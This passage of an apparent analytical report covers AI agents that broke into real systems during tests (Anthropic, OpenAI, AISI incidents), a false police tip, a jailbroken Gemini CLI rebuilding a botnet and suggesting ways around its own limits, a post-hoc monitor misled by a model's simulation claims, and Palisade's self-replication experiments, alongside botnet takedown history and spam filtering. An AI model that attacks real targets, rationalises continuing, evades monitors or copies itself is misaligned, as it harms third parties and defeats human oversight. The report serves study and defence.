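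OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. In each, a model was trying to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target. The model was told that there was no internet access, but a testing partner's environment had a live connection.

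In four runs Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and attacked that company instead. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It identified the system as real in all four runs but never stopped for that reason. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application through an exposed debugging page and other well-known weaknesses. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

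Anthropic contacted the victims on 27 July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had detected the activity. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Some press accounts, including Hindustan Times', say that two of the three had not noticed, which could suggest that the third had. Elsewhere in its report, Anthropic says without qualification that the affected organisations had not detected the activity, but it does not explain how it knew this about the third.

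A later assessment, Anthropic (2026), states that the models never tried to hide evidence of their actions, so stealth does not explain the failure to notice them. It also states that each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software, was much quicker. In the third incident, Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional company's staff to install a package that did not exist. It tried and failed to pay for a phone number to open an email account, then published a malicious package under the missing package's name. PyPI's automated security systems removed it after about an hour.

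Within an hour, fifteen real systems had downloaded and run the package. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them for malware. The package copied credentials from the company's scanner, and Mythos 5 used them to get further into the company's systems. Anthropic thinks the scanner had treated packages from PyPI as safe to install.

In August, while collecting records for an outside review, Anthropic found test runs that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

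The four incidents occurred in seven runs, about one record in 69 million. Laboratories therefore also face a base-rate problem, although they can read everything an agent did and much of what it wrote while reasoning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company mostly ran automated reviews of a sample of test records after the fact, and that its monitoring neglected tests run by outside partners.

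Reading the records can also mislead. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old incidents, those that watch an agent live and block its actions reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads the reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's staff had made much the same mistake in July, when they attributed the attacks largely to the models' false belief that the targets were simulated. They later concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

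### Defences that worked without recognition

On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, another Anthropic model, was inventing tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page asked for tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia, and the model submitted a false one, saying it remembered someone in the area who matched the description. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions banned creating accounts, entering personal data and making purchases, but did not ban submitting forms.

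The police website put the tip in a spam folder, and no homicide investigator saw it. Officials have not explained why it was filtered. Anthropic found the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The often-quoted figure of 72 days is the time Anthropic took to notice, and the police learned of the incident 81 days after the tip. PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026) dates the tip to 28 July, which would shorten both periods by ten days. It also quotes a police spokesman who says that people vet every tip before an investigator acts on it, so the spam filter was not the only safeguard.

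Anthropic's agents also filed 20 visa applications on the US State Department's website. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, all were incomplete, so the department did not process them. This case and the previous one were part of a larger set that Anthropic found in late September. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* lists other kinds, including exploiting basic software flaws to run commands and bypassing limits on access to public data. Anthropic judged that the real-world effects were minimal.

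Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, dealt with a more deliberate attempt in July. It ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations (AISI, 2026). Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that 17 of the actions came from runs of Mythos 5, and that the human maintainer one agent targeted rejected its code.

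A maintainer, who decides which changes from strangers go into a shared program, can reject a bad change without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote it. The institute's own staff discovered the activity on 28 July when they noticed unusual data transfers leaving their research systems, and they contained it within about an hour. They were monitoring the network generally and had no alarm designed for agents.

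The spam filter, the form check and the maintainer's review all stopped an agent when it asked for something. The three break-ins that Anthropic found in July involved no such request to a person, and the models got in through weak passwords and open pages. When a defence works without anyone recognising the agent, nobody warns anyone else. The Philadelphia police, for example, had no reason to tell another city about one message in a spam folder.

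### Victims that learned from others

Outside observers found some of the contacts. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Transluce, an AI research laboratory, traced a primitive, failed attack on the US Education Department's website, presumably by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had already disclosed that its agents had interacted in unintended ways with the Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that in early September OpenAI confirmed an outside report that a swarm of agents had taken over DSEwiki, a little-known German wiki, and used it to exchange messages.

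The Australian case is less clear. ITPro says an OpenAI agent hacked a national healthcare database while doing research, whereas The Indian Express describes the target as a statistics portal run by the Australian government. The harm could differ greatly depending on which is right, since a statistics portal may hold no patient records. In the Google case, Hindustan Times cites Reuters, which cites The Wall Street Journal as reporting that Gemini reached the internet during a test and hacked three companies. It is unknown whether those companies noticed.

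CERT-In reported in its advisory of 15 October, "AI Agents as Attack Vectors" (CIAD-2026-0049), that none of the Indian organisations entered by AI laboratories' agents had detected the access (Mint, 2026). Every case came to light only when an AI company reported it after an internal review. The agents got in with credentials left in application settings, public code and cloud accounts with excessive permissions. They sometimes recovered the same credential again and reused it in a separate operation, so those organisations had more than one chance to notice.

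The advisory does not name the organisations or the AI companies, and The Indian Express lists the length of the attacks among the facts still missing. The finding that none of these victims noticed is firm, but nobody can calculate a dwell time without knowing how long the attacks lasted.

CERT-In discovered the criminals' campaign itself, through forensic work and its own search for threats.

### How people fare against human intruders

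Victims often fail to notice human intruders too. *M-Trends 2025*, the annual report of Google's security company Mandiant, covers break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2024. The median time between a break-in and its discovery was 11 days. Victims found 43 per cent of the intrusions themselves and learned of the other 57 per cent from someone else, such as the police, a security company or the attacker, who typically sent a ransom note. The median was 10 days when the victim found the intruder, 26 days when an outsider raised the alarm and 5 days when the attacker did.

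Hugging Face took four to six days to notice, which is faster than the typical victim. The months that passed for Anthropic's victims are not directly comparable with Mandiant's 26 days, because Mandiant usually counts time during which an intruder still has access. Anthropic's models stopped when their test run ended, after 34 hours at most, and the owners did not know for the remaining months that anything had happened. An owner in that position is still exposed, because the passwords the agent found still work for anyone else who finds them.

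Ransom notes also shorten the dwell time of human intruders. A laboratory's stray agent never sends one, so it is fairer to compare it with intrusions that victims found themselves, where the median was 10 days, or that outsiders reported, where it was 26 days.

It is tempting to set the 43 per cent against the record for agents. Five or more victims have a known result: Hugging Face noticed, while Anthropic's two and at least two in India did not. Suppose that each of five victims had a 43 per cent chance of noticing, as with human intruders. The chance that at most one would notice is:

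0.57⁵ + 5 × 0.43 × 0.57⁴ ≈ 0.06 + 0.23 = 29 per cent

A result like this would not be surprising even if agents were no harder to notice than people. If there were ten victims and only one noticed, the probability of so few noticing would fall to about 3 per cent under the same assumption, so the conclusion depends on how many organisations CERT-In's "none" covers. Reports of the advisory don't include that number. The calculation also assumes that the victims are independent and that they are a fair sample, and both assumptions are false.

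In a Cloud Security Alliance poll of 228 security specialists, published in March 2026, 68 per cent said their organisations could not reliably distinguish AI agents from staff. However, the question concerned agents that companies had let in themselves, and respondents were judging their own organisations' abilities, so the result reflects confidence more than performance.

### What the published cases leave out

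Much of the public record began with Hugging Face, which detected an intruder and disclosed the break-in. OpenAI then discovered its own part in it, and OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search old test runs. If Hugging Face had missed the break-in, OpenAI might still have traced its agents, since it was already cancelling credentials on 19 July, but Anthropic would have had less reason to look. The months in the table depend as much on when laboratories began searching as on how good the victims were at detecting intruders.

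A laboratory can find intrusions only by its own agents, and only where it kept records. Criminals do not report their victims, so an agent of theirs that enters with a valid password and leaves unnoticed would not appear in any record. The known cases therefore make the situation look better than it is.

Other omissions have the opposite effect. An organisation whose login page blocked an agent has no incident to report, and may not know that the visitor was an agent. CERT-In's list covers organisations that agents had entered, so it omits those that kept agents out. There may be many of these. The research model that scanned 9,000 targets got into one company, although the count does not show how many of the others it seriously tried to enter.

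Mandiant's sample is biased in its own way, because it consists of organisations that hired an expensive investigator after an intrusion. Neither set of figures shows how often ordinary organisations notice intruders of either kind.

The total could also be much larger. According to ITPro, OpenAI and Anthropic may be investigating tens of thousands of breaches by their agents. The claim is vague, and a "breach" may include anything from stealing a database to filling in a form that should have been left blank. Even if the true number were a small fraction of that, the published cases would be a tiny and unrepresentative share of the total.

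### Old weaknesses or a new attacker

Sandeep Shukla, who directs the Indian Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, told The Indian Express that the lesson was about "our organisations failing to do their job". He argued that none of the attacks in India had needed a zero-day, and that this showed how poor the victims' security was. Misra and Guerrero-Saade, discussed in the first section, also think lax security was at fault, but they blame whoever ran the laboratories' tests.

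Figures from Kaspersky, a security company, fit Shukla's view. Its general manager for India, Jaydeep Singh, said that attackers got in through valid accounts, public-facing applications or trusted relationships in more than 80 per cent of the attacks the company investigated in 2025. The agents used the routes that human attackers already favoured. Elastic likewise called the path through Hugging Face familiar and said its existing rules covered such behaviour, though it has a commercial interest in those rules.

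Others accept that the weaknesses are old but think the danger has changed. Roshmik Saha of the data security company Skyflow argued that a flaw that was manageable when people had to find it becomes more serious once agents can find and exploit it on their own. Yash Kadakia, founder of the AI security consultancy Sky Brigade, thought the advisory's most damning line was the one saying that the victims had failed to notice. Rajesh Chhabra of the security company Acronis attributed part of the difficulty to the use of freely available tools, which leave no unique malware signature to trace.

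CERT-In found conventional lapses behind every recent incident, which supports Shukla. It also said that AI had exploited those lapses "faster, more exhaustively and at greater scale than human attackers", which supports the other side. However, the only speed measurement it reported was for the criminals' campaign, not the laboratories' agents.

Saha's point is stronger for weaknesses that survive because nobody looks for them. A forgotten test page with a weak password might go untouched for years if a person has to decide whether the company behind it is worth an afternoon's work. Obscurity protects the page much less from an agent that can check thousands of targets in one run.

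Shukla's explanation would also predict that companies with strong engineering teams kept the agents out, but Hugging Face and OpenAI did not. Willison (2026) called the attack on Hugging Face "very sophisticated", and it used flaws in how the company's own software read datasets. At OpenAI the agents used zero-days in the package server. Old mistakes also helped the agents, which found a leaked credential in a public archive, used a recently published Linux flaw that OpenAI had not yet patched on that machine, and took advantage of accounts with too many permissions.

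Better upkeep would probably have prevented the break-ins at Anthropic's victims and in India. At OpenAI, it would have hindered the agents after they took control of the package server on 26 June through a flaw that had no patch yet. OpenAI did not notice the takeover until the server failed eight days later.

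## Taking down botnets, and what could be taken down for an AI agent

OpenAI could shut down the intruders at Hugging Face once it knew they were its own agents, because it ran both the model and the machines. Botnet owners don't give defenders this kind of help, so companies and police have learned to cut the owners off from the machines they have hijacked. How long this works depends on how orders reach those machines and how easily the owners can start again.

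### How orders reach a botnet, and how defenders stop them

In the simplest design, every hijacked machine contacts one server whose address is written into the malware. Defenders read the address from a captured copy and ask the hosting company to take the server offline, or ask a court to order it. The whole botnet then stops receiving orders.

Criminals responded by giving the malware a formula that turns the date into a list of domain names. Each day the hijacked machines try the names, and the operator has to register only one to reach every machine. But defenders who extract the formula can work out the same list in advance. They register the names first and point them at their own server, called a sinkhole. The machines then report to the defenders, who can count them.

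A peer-to-peer botnet doesn't need a central server or a domain name. Each hijacked machine keeps a list of others and passes orders to them. Defenders break the network by joining it with their own machines and sending the others false addresses until their lists lead only to the defenders. This is called poisoning the lists.

Police can also arrest the operator, who would otherwise rebuild the botnet. They often know who he is but cannot arrest him because he lives in a country that will not extradite him.

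In late 2008 the spam botnet Srizbi lost its control servers when the hosting facility McColo went offline. In an early attempt to keep the criminals from reconnecting, the security firm FireEye and its partners registered the domain names that the infected machines would try next. After about two weeks FireEye could no longer pay for the names, and the criminals regained control, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security.

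### Conficker: from 250 names a day to 50,000

The Conficker worm appeared on 21 November 2008 and built a botnet of several million Windows computers. Four weeks earlier, Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw the worm used, but the security firm Qualys estimated that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January. The infected machines mostly waited for instructions, and nobody knew what the botnet was for.

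The first version of Conficker generated 250 domain names a day under five endings, such as .com and .org. A second version, released at the end of December, generated its own list under eight endings and also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords. Researchers easily worked out the formula and began buying the names by hand. CircleID (2009) put the cost of registering 500 names a day at thousands of dollars daily, indefinitely.

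The solution was to go to the registries, which run each domain ending. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, agreed to waive its fees, something it had never been asked to do before. China's registry joined quickly. On 12 February 2009 Microsoft announced the Conficker Working Group and a $250,000 reward for information leading to the author's arrest. By then the group had registered every name for the next ten days.

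The author had encrypted the update system, so owning a domain name did not let anyone else command the machines. The group could keep the author out, but it could not order the machines to delete the worm.

Four days after the announcement, researchers identified a variant that could receive updates without contacting a listed domain name. Version C, a larger rewrite, followed at the end of the month. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 domain names a day under more than 100 endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. It also had a peer-to-peer network.

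Each machine would try only 500 of the 50,000 names. If the author obtained a single name that the defenders had missed, the share of machines asking for it on a given day would be:

500 / 50,000 = 1 per cent

Out of a million machines, that is 10,000. Under the earlier versions, one missed name could have reached every machine that worked through its list. The larger list therefore made each missed name less useful to the author, but the 10,000 updated machines could pass the update to the rest through the peer-to-peer network.

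The longer list also made gaps more likely. In March, when the group still had only 500 names a day to block, it missed two or three that month (The Rendon Group gives both figures), and more machines upgraded to version C. At that rate, about one miss in 5,000 to 8,000 names, a daily list of 50,000 would have six to ten gaps every day.

The group had less than three weeks to recruit the registries of more than 100 countries. ICANN had never tried to reach them all in an emergency. Some registries wanted court orders, and one mistook the request for a threat. The great majority cooperated, and by 1 April the group had blocked every name. A week later the malware's author used the peer-to-peer network to install a spam program and fake antivirus software, which prompted victims to pay, on machines infected with version C. The update removed itself on 3 May.

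Some generated names already had owners. Millions of machines were due to contact one of them, a Southwest Airlines address, on 13 March, but the airline redirected it to a sinkhole in time. The group took down other sites that it could not verify, and sometimes had to restore a legitimate one after its owner complained.

### What the defenders thought had worked

The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the working group, and all but one called it at least a qualified success at slowing the worm and keeping its author from using the botnet for a major attack. They gave the most credit to ICANN and the national registries, followed by the trust between people who already knew each other.

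They were much harder on themselves about cleaning infected computers, which one called an "absolute failure". A year after the outbreak, between five and thirteen million machines still carried the first two versions. Version C infections had fallen from over a million internet addresses in April to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December. The worm's author was never identified. One member described the US government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", although the government had funded some of the research into how the worm worked.

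The members judged their own work and reviewed the draft, so the verdict is lenient. They also conceded that the malware's author did not seem to have tried very hard, and that a determined one would have found a gap in the blocking. It is impossible to tell whether the blocking prevented a disaster or only denied a cautious criminal an easy income.

The effort against Conficker had no natural end. In November 2009, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009), more than 300 organisations were still involved, and the group sent 110 registry operators a new list every month. Some national registries later said they would stop. When members were asked what advice they would give themselves a year earlier, they most often said to prepare for a longer fight. They also suggested paying two or three people to do the daily work, since most of the volunteers had other jobs.

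### How long takedowns last

GameOver Zeus stole bank logins and spread ransomware. Its machines communicated through a peer-to-peer network, with automatically generated domain names as a fallback, so at the end of May 2014 the FBI, foreign police forces and security companies attacked both at once. They poisoned the peer lists, and a US court let them redirect the domains. American prosecutors charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, who stayed out of their reach. About six weeks later, researchers found a new version without the peer-to-peer network. Its operators had to rebuild the botnet almost from nothing because the defenders still controlled the old machines.

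Emotet infected computers through email and sold access to them to other criminals. In January 2021 police in eight countries took over its servers, and Ukraine arrested two suspects. The police could then send commands to the infected machines, and in April they used this connection to send a program that removed Emotet. Conficker's opponents had not been able to do this. Emotet returned in November, when its operators distributed it to machines that another botnet, TrickBot, had already hijacked.

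In May 2025 Microsoft and several governments seized or blocked about 2,300 domain names used by Lumma, a password-stealing program that its developers rented out to other criminals. The security company Trend Micro reported in July that Lumma's activity was back near its old level. Activity fell again in the autumn, after somebody published alleged personal details of its developers.

| Botnet or malware | Main measure | What followed | How long it held |
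|---|---|---|---|
| Srizbi, 2008 | Registering names first | Criminals regained control | About two weeks |
| Conficker, first two versions, 2009 | Registries blocked the names | Some machines upgraded through gaps; millions stayed infected | Still holding when The Rendon Group wrote |
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | Peer lists and names, together | New version after about six weeks | Operators lost the old network |
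| Emotet, 2021 | Police ran the servers and removed the malware | Return through another botnet | About ten months |
| Lumma, 2025 | Seizing and blocking names | Activity near its old level | About two months |

In these five cases, the setback was longer when the criminals lost the hijacked machines as well as the addresses they used. Hijacking machines takes time, unless the criminals can use ones that someone else has already hijacked. The cases were chosen for their fame, so they prove little about takedowns in general.

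### What an AI agent depends on

An AI agent can carry on without orders, but it needs a model to choose its steps, computing power to run the model, accounts or stolen keys to access services, and money for anything it doesn't steal. Each is a possible point to stop the agent, and the model is the strongest chokepoint when a company runs it.

Anthropic used that chokepoint in September 2025. It noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, and traced it to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes the Chinese state sponsors. The operators had told the model they worked for a security firm doing legitimate tests. They aimed it at about 30 organisations and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. Over about ten days, Anthropic closed the accounts as it found them and warned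 the victims and the authorities.

Anthropic could close the accounts by itself, while the Conficker Working Group needed the help of more than a hundred domain registries. But Anthropic first had to notice the misuse, and the people behind it could still open new accounts or switch to an open-weight model.

In 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal known as "bandcampro" used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to run a botnet of eight computers in a dental clinic. He got past the model's restrictions by posing as an authorised security tester. According to Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure*, firewalls and antivirus software began to block the route the infected computers used, so on 23 March he told the agent to move them to a new command server.

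The agent followed a plain-English guide it had written earlier. It set up the server, fixed the errors that came up, and finished the first migration in six minutes. It then found that traffic was split between the old server and the new one, told him to shut the old one down, and checked that every machine had reconnected. Three text files, about 5 KB in total, held everything an agent would need to do it again.

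Trend Micro, which analysed the logs, told The Hacker News that takedowns still work but have much less impact, since an operator who loses a server can have another within minutes. A server can be replaced that quickly, but the operator in these logs moved to a new one while he still controlled the old one. After a seizure, a new server is useless until the infected machines can find it, and defenders who hold the address those machines contact can prevent that. Srizbi's operators had the same problem until FireEye ran out of money to hold the addresses. It is unclear whether the clinic's malware had a second way to reach its operator.

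The researchers also estimated that an experienced developer could write the code in a day. Having the files therefore saves a skilled gang hours, which is little compared with the ten months that Emotet was offline. The files matter more to a criminal who could not have built the server himself, and he can send them to others in a message.

He still relied on Google to run the model, another firm to host the server and Cloudflare to carry the traffic, and any of them could cut him off. Gemini also refused his request for a program that would spread by itself to as many machines as possible. According to The Hacker News, Gemini then suggested ways to get around the limits by hand.

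The Toronto worm had no such provider, because its open-weight model could run on a stolen GPU. Defenders can't act against an agent like that through a provider, as they did with GTG-1002, and have to look at computing power instead.

### Whether an agent can copy itself

RepliBench, a set of tests by AISI, divides self-replication into obtaining a model's weights (its parameters), obtaining computing power, installing the model on the new machine, and keeping access to that machine. The tasks are simplified, and include passing the identity checks of financial services and buying computing time from a cloud provider.

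AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had success rates above 60 per cent. The leading models did best at getting money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves on a computer and staying there.

These figures come from separate tasks, whereas a real agent has to complete them in sequence and without being caught. Suppose that an agent had a 60 per cent chance at each of the four stages, and that the stages were independent. It would complete the sequence in:

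0.6⁴ ≈ 13 per cent

of its attempts, before counting any defences. AISI itself thought that models of that time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. In AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* it adds that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the world, or that it would try.

In May 2026 Palisade Research tested the whole sequence by telling agents to break into a server and install a working copy of a model there (Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). The open-weight models copied themselves. The commercial models cannot reach their own weights, so they installed the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B instead.

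| Model | Runs that gained full control of the server | Runs that ended with a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight, smaller) | 58% | 33% |

The three Claude models almost always broke into their targets. They differed in how well they then copied and started the model, which AISI had found to be the weak point in 2025. A defender relying on that weakness would have lost the advantage within a year, at least on easy targets.

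The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it made a working copy in only 7 per cent of the total. Rewording the task often overcame the refusals, and anyone who has an open-weight model can train it not to refuse.

In a further trial, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. This took two hours and 41 minutes, and nobody stepped in after the first instruction. The researchers stopped the trial after the third copy. They had stored the address of the next target on each machine in advance.

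The targets were also easy. Each had one simple flaw, no defences, and a login stored where a real website would rarely keep one. Each also had a GPU large enough for the model, which few servers reachable from the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines would be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

### How fast defenders would have to be

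Air and colleagues point out that a self-replicating agent has no single off switch. Like a worm, though, it dies out if defenders shut copies down before they have made, on average, one working copy each.

Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in a third of its attempts, so it needs about three attempts per new copy. A successful replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. If an attempt takes an hour and targets are plentiful, defenders have about three hours to stop a copy before it makes another. Air and colleagues compare this with the median of 10 days that organisations take to notice an intruder, which is far too slow.

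If targets are scarce, however, a 10-day response could be fast enough. An agent that needs a week to find each suitable server would take three weeks to make one new copy. In this example, the response would be too slow if the agent found targets more often than once every three and a third days. No published test shows whether a real agent would find them faster or slower than that.

Defenders could look for the transfer of about 119 GB needed to copy the larger Qwen model, and for unexplained GPU activity afterward. The agents used several transfer methods, and AI companies often move large models, so these signs are weaker at an AI company than at a hospital. In some runs the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the previous machine. If a worm depended on these downloads, Hugging Face might notice the requests.

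### Whether an agent could pay its way

An agent that can't steal enough computing power has to rent it. Air and colleagues put the price of the GPU that runs Qwen3.6-27B at one to two dollars an hour, which is $720 to $1,440 for a 30-day month. A copy that earned less than that would stop when the bill came due, unless someone else paid.

In a 2024 analysis of what it called rogue replication, METR found no decisive obstacle to agents supporting themselves in large numbers. Agents could make money through fraud, such as emailing false invoices to businesses, and the authorities would find it hard to shut down agents spread over many small, hidden groups of machines. The analysis assumed agents more capable than those of the time, and such agents remain a forecast. In a later study, quoted in Vermes's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, METR expected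 agents running without permission to become considerably more robust within months.

Fraud requires bank accounts and money mules, which criminals already find difficult to get. Renting servers also exposes the agent to a cloud company that can check its customers and close their accounts. RepliBench suggests that identity checks may not stop a capable model, but its tests were simplified, and a provider can still act on a victim's complaint.

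A model that can replicate itself will not necessarily try to. By the end of 2025 AISI had seen no model try to replicate without prompting. Other researchers have provoked attempts. In one experiment cited by Air and colleagues, more than half the models tested tried to copy themselves when they controlled a group of servers and were under pressure to keep a service running.

### Proposals for an agent that has already spread

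The most ordinary way to remove an agent spread over many machines is to clean those machines. The Conficker group failed at this because millions of the infected machines were personal computers whose owners did not update them. Servers with large GPUs are fewer and usually have a professional administrator, so an agent confined to them would be easier to remove. That advantage would disappear if small models could soon run on cheap household devices, as Zhou and Freeman expect.

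Vermeer (2025), of the American policy institute RAND, examined three emergency measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. A government could in principle carry out each of them alone and at short notice against a worldwide, catastrophic threat. He found none of them reliable, according to Deep News' summary of the paper, *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025).

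One way to disable the computers an AI agent runs on would be to explode nuclear weapons high above the atmosphere, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. It would also damage power grids, hospitals and water supplies, while shielded machines might survive. Another nuclear power could mistake the explosion for the start of an attack.

Shutting down the internet worldwide would leave every copy of the agent running on its own machine, but the copies could not spread or reach a remote model. Thousands of independent networks would have to disconnect. The Conficker group needed weeks to persuade about a hundred registries just to block some domain names that almost nobody used. A shutdown would also stop payments and deliveries, and it would cut defenders off from one another, as happened to the sites that turned off their mail in 1988.

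The third measure is to release a specialised AI program that hunts the rogue agent or competes with it for computing power. Somebody tried something similar in 2003 by releasing Welchia, a worm that removed another worm, Blaster, and installed Microsoft's patch. Welchia's traffic disrupted networks, including the US Navy's. Police removed Emotet much more safely because they sent their removal program only to machines that already took commands from servers the police controlled. A self-sustaining agent might not accept commands from anyone, and then defenders would have to break into each machine to clean it.

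Any of these decisions would also depend on knowing what was responsible for the attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* crisis exercises, participants played a committee of the US National Security Council advising the president during a global cyberattack. About a week into the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it, with no known motive. Attribution emerged as a key need because it would shape how other countries responded. Hugging Face, for example, learned only through OpenAI whose agents had attacked it.

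## Spam and online fraud: filtering, and pressure on the money

Spammers rebuild after a takedown as long as spam is profitable, so mail companies, banks and researchers have also tried to stop spam from reaching readers and money from reaching spammers. Filters have to separate bad messages and payments from good ones, which becomes harder when a language model tailors each message to its recipient. Cutting off payments works only against someone who needs money.

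### Judging the sender

A mail server can judge a message before reading it, because it sees the internet address of the machine delivering it. An address that has sent ordinary mail for years has a better reputation than one that suddenly sends mail to thousands of strangers. Mail companies share lists of addresses to refuse, called blocklists. The Composite Blocking List, for example, gathered its addresses from spamtraps, which are mailboxes that work like honeypots and exist only to catch spam.

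For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a spam botnet, and checked this list every half hour. Of the 40,864 hijacked machines that reported on their deliveries, 81 per cent appeared on the list at some point. Most of these had already been listed, typically for about four days, when the researchers first saw them receive orders to send spam. The other listed machines were typically added within an hour and a half afterwards. Many smaller mail domains, however, seemed to have no effective defence.

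Once blocklists led mail servers to refuse mail from spammers' own machines, spammers began to send it through other people's. Kanich and colleagues say this pressure drove the creation of large botnets.

Filtering by sender reputation ignores a message's content, so fluent writing doesn't help a message from a bad address get through. This filtering fails when the sender uses someone else's address that has a good reputation. For example, an agent could write from a supplier's hijacked mailbox, whose address the recipient has trusted for years.

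### Judging the words

A statistical filter works from mail that people have already sorted. It counts how often each word occurs in spam and in wanted mail, then uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that a new message is spam from the words it contains. The figures below are invented.

| Word | Spam containing it | Wanted mail containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 8% | 0.1% | 80 |
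| cheap | 10% | 2% | 5 |
| order | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| invoice | 4% | 2% | 2 |
| attached | 6% | 6% | 1 |
| meeting | 1% | 5% | 0.2 |

Suppose that half of all mail is spam, so the odds start at 1 to 1. Each word multiplies the odds by its ratio. For a message containing "pills", "cheap" and "order", the odds become:

80 × 5 × 2 = 800 to 1, or 99.9 per cent

A fraudster could instead write to an accountant about the invoice attached after Tuesday's meeting. The odds are then:

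2 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.4 to 1, or 29 per cent

A filter that discards any message it rates as more than 95 per cent likely to be spam blocks the advertisement for pills but delivers the false invoice. Lowering the limit to 25 per cent would block the invoice too, along with every genuine message that uses the same words. The filter's ratings are also exaggerated, because words such as "cheap" and "pills" tend to occur together and the calculation treats each as separate evidence. A better calculation would still not catch the invoice, because the fraudster has written what a colleague would write.

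Writing each message afresh also makes user reports much less useful. If a million people receive the same text, the first few hundred reports provide the data that protects everyone else, but a report of a message written for one person protects hardly anyone.

Spammers were already varying their messages in 2008. The operators of the Storm botnet sent templates to hijacked machines, which filled in random subject lines and other details so that no two messages were identical. But the messages still sold pills and contained a link. Filters kept nearly all of the messages out of inboxes in the campaigns that Kanich and colleagues followed. Of every 100,000 pharmacy messages sent to their test accounts, about seven reached the inbox at Gmail, two at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter on somewhat lenient settings let through 131.

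A fraudster can use a language model to change a message's story as well as its wording, but still has to ask the recipient for something, such as a payment, a password or a click, and give a destination for it. However well the message is written, a filter can compare the bank account on an invoice with the supplier's usual one, or check whether the linked website was registered in the past week.

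### Scoring payments and accounts

Banks, shops and online platforms give each payment or new account a fraud score. They look for unusual speed, such as twenty purchases on one card in ten minutes, for a single device behind many accounts, and for accounts that share a phone number, address or card. None of these signs proves fraud, so the company adds them up and uses the score to decide whether to let the customer through, ask for more proof or refuse.

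For *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues bought undercover from illegal online pharmacies and sellers of pirated software, and encountered the sellers' own fraud scoring. The sellers screened buyers partly because a bank may close a seller's account over too many disputed payments. They compared the buyer's apparent location with the delivery address and the card's billing address, and they profiled email addresses. The researchers had to match each order's internet address and phone number to its delivery address. Some sellers then refused every card from particular issuers, so the researchers had to find more issuers willing to work with them.

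To open a hundred accounts, an agent also needs a hundred plausible combinations of device, location, phone number and card. Fluent writing does not provide any of these, and opening the accounts quickly makes the agent look more suspicious.

Platforms can also detect fake accounts from patterns in how they are registered. Researchers once paid about $5,000 for 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers and identified the sellers' registration patterns. Immediately after Twitter suspended the matching accounts, 90 per cent of newly bought ones did not work on delivery. Two weeks later the figure was 50 per cent, so the sellers had begun to adapt.

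Google (2015) reported that its work against bulk registration had made Google accounts 30 to 40 per cent more expensive on the black market. The increase hurts a criminal who needs thousands of accounts but would hardly affect an agent that needs only one.

### What 350 million messages earned

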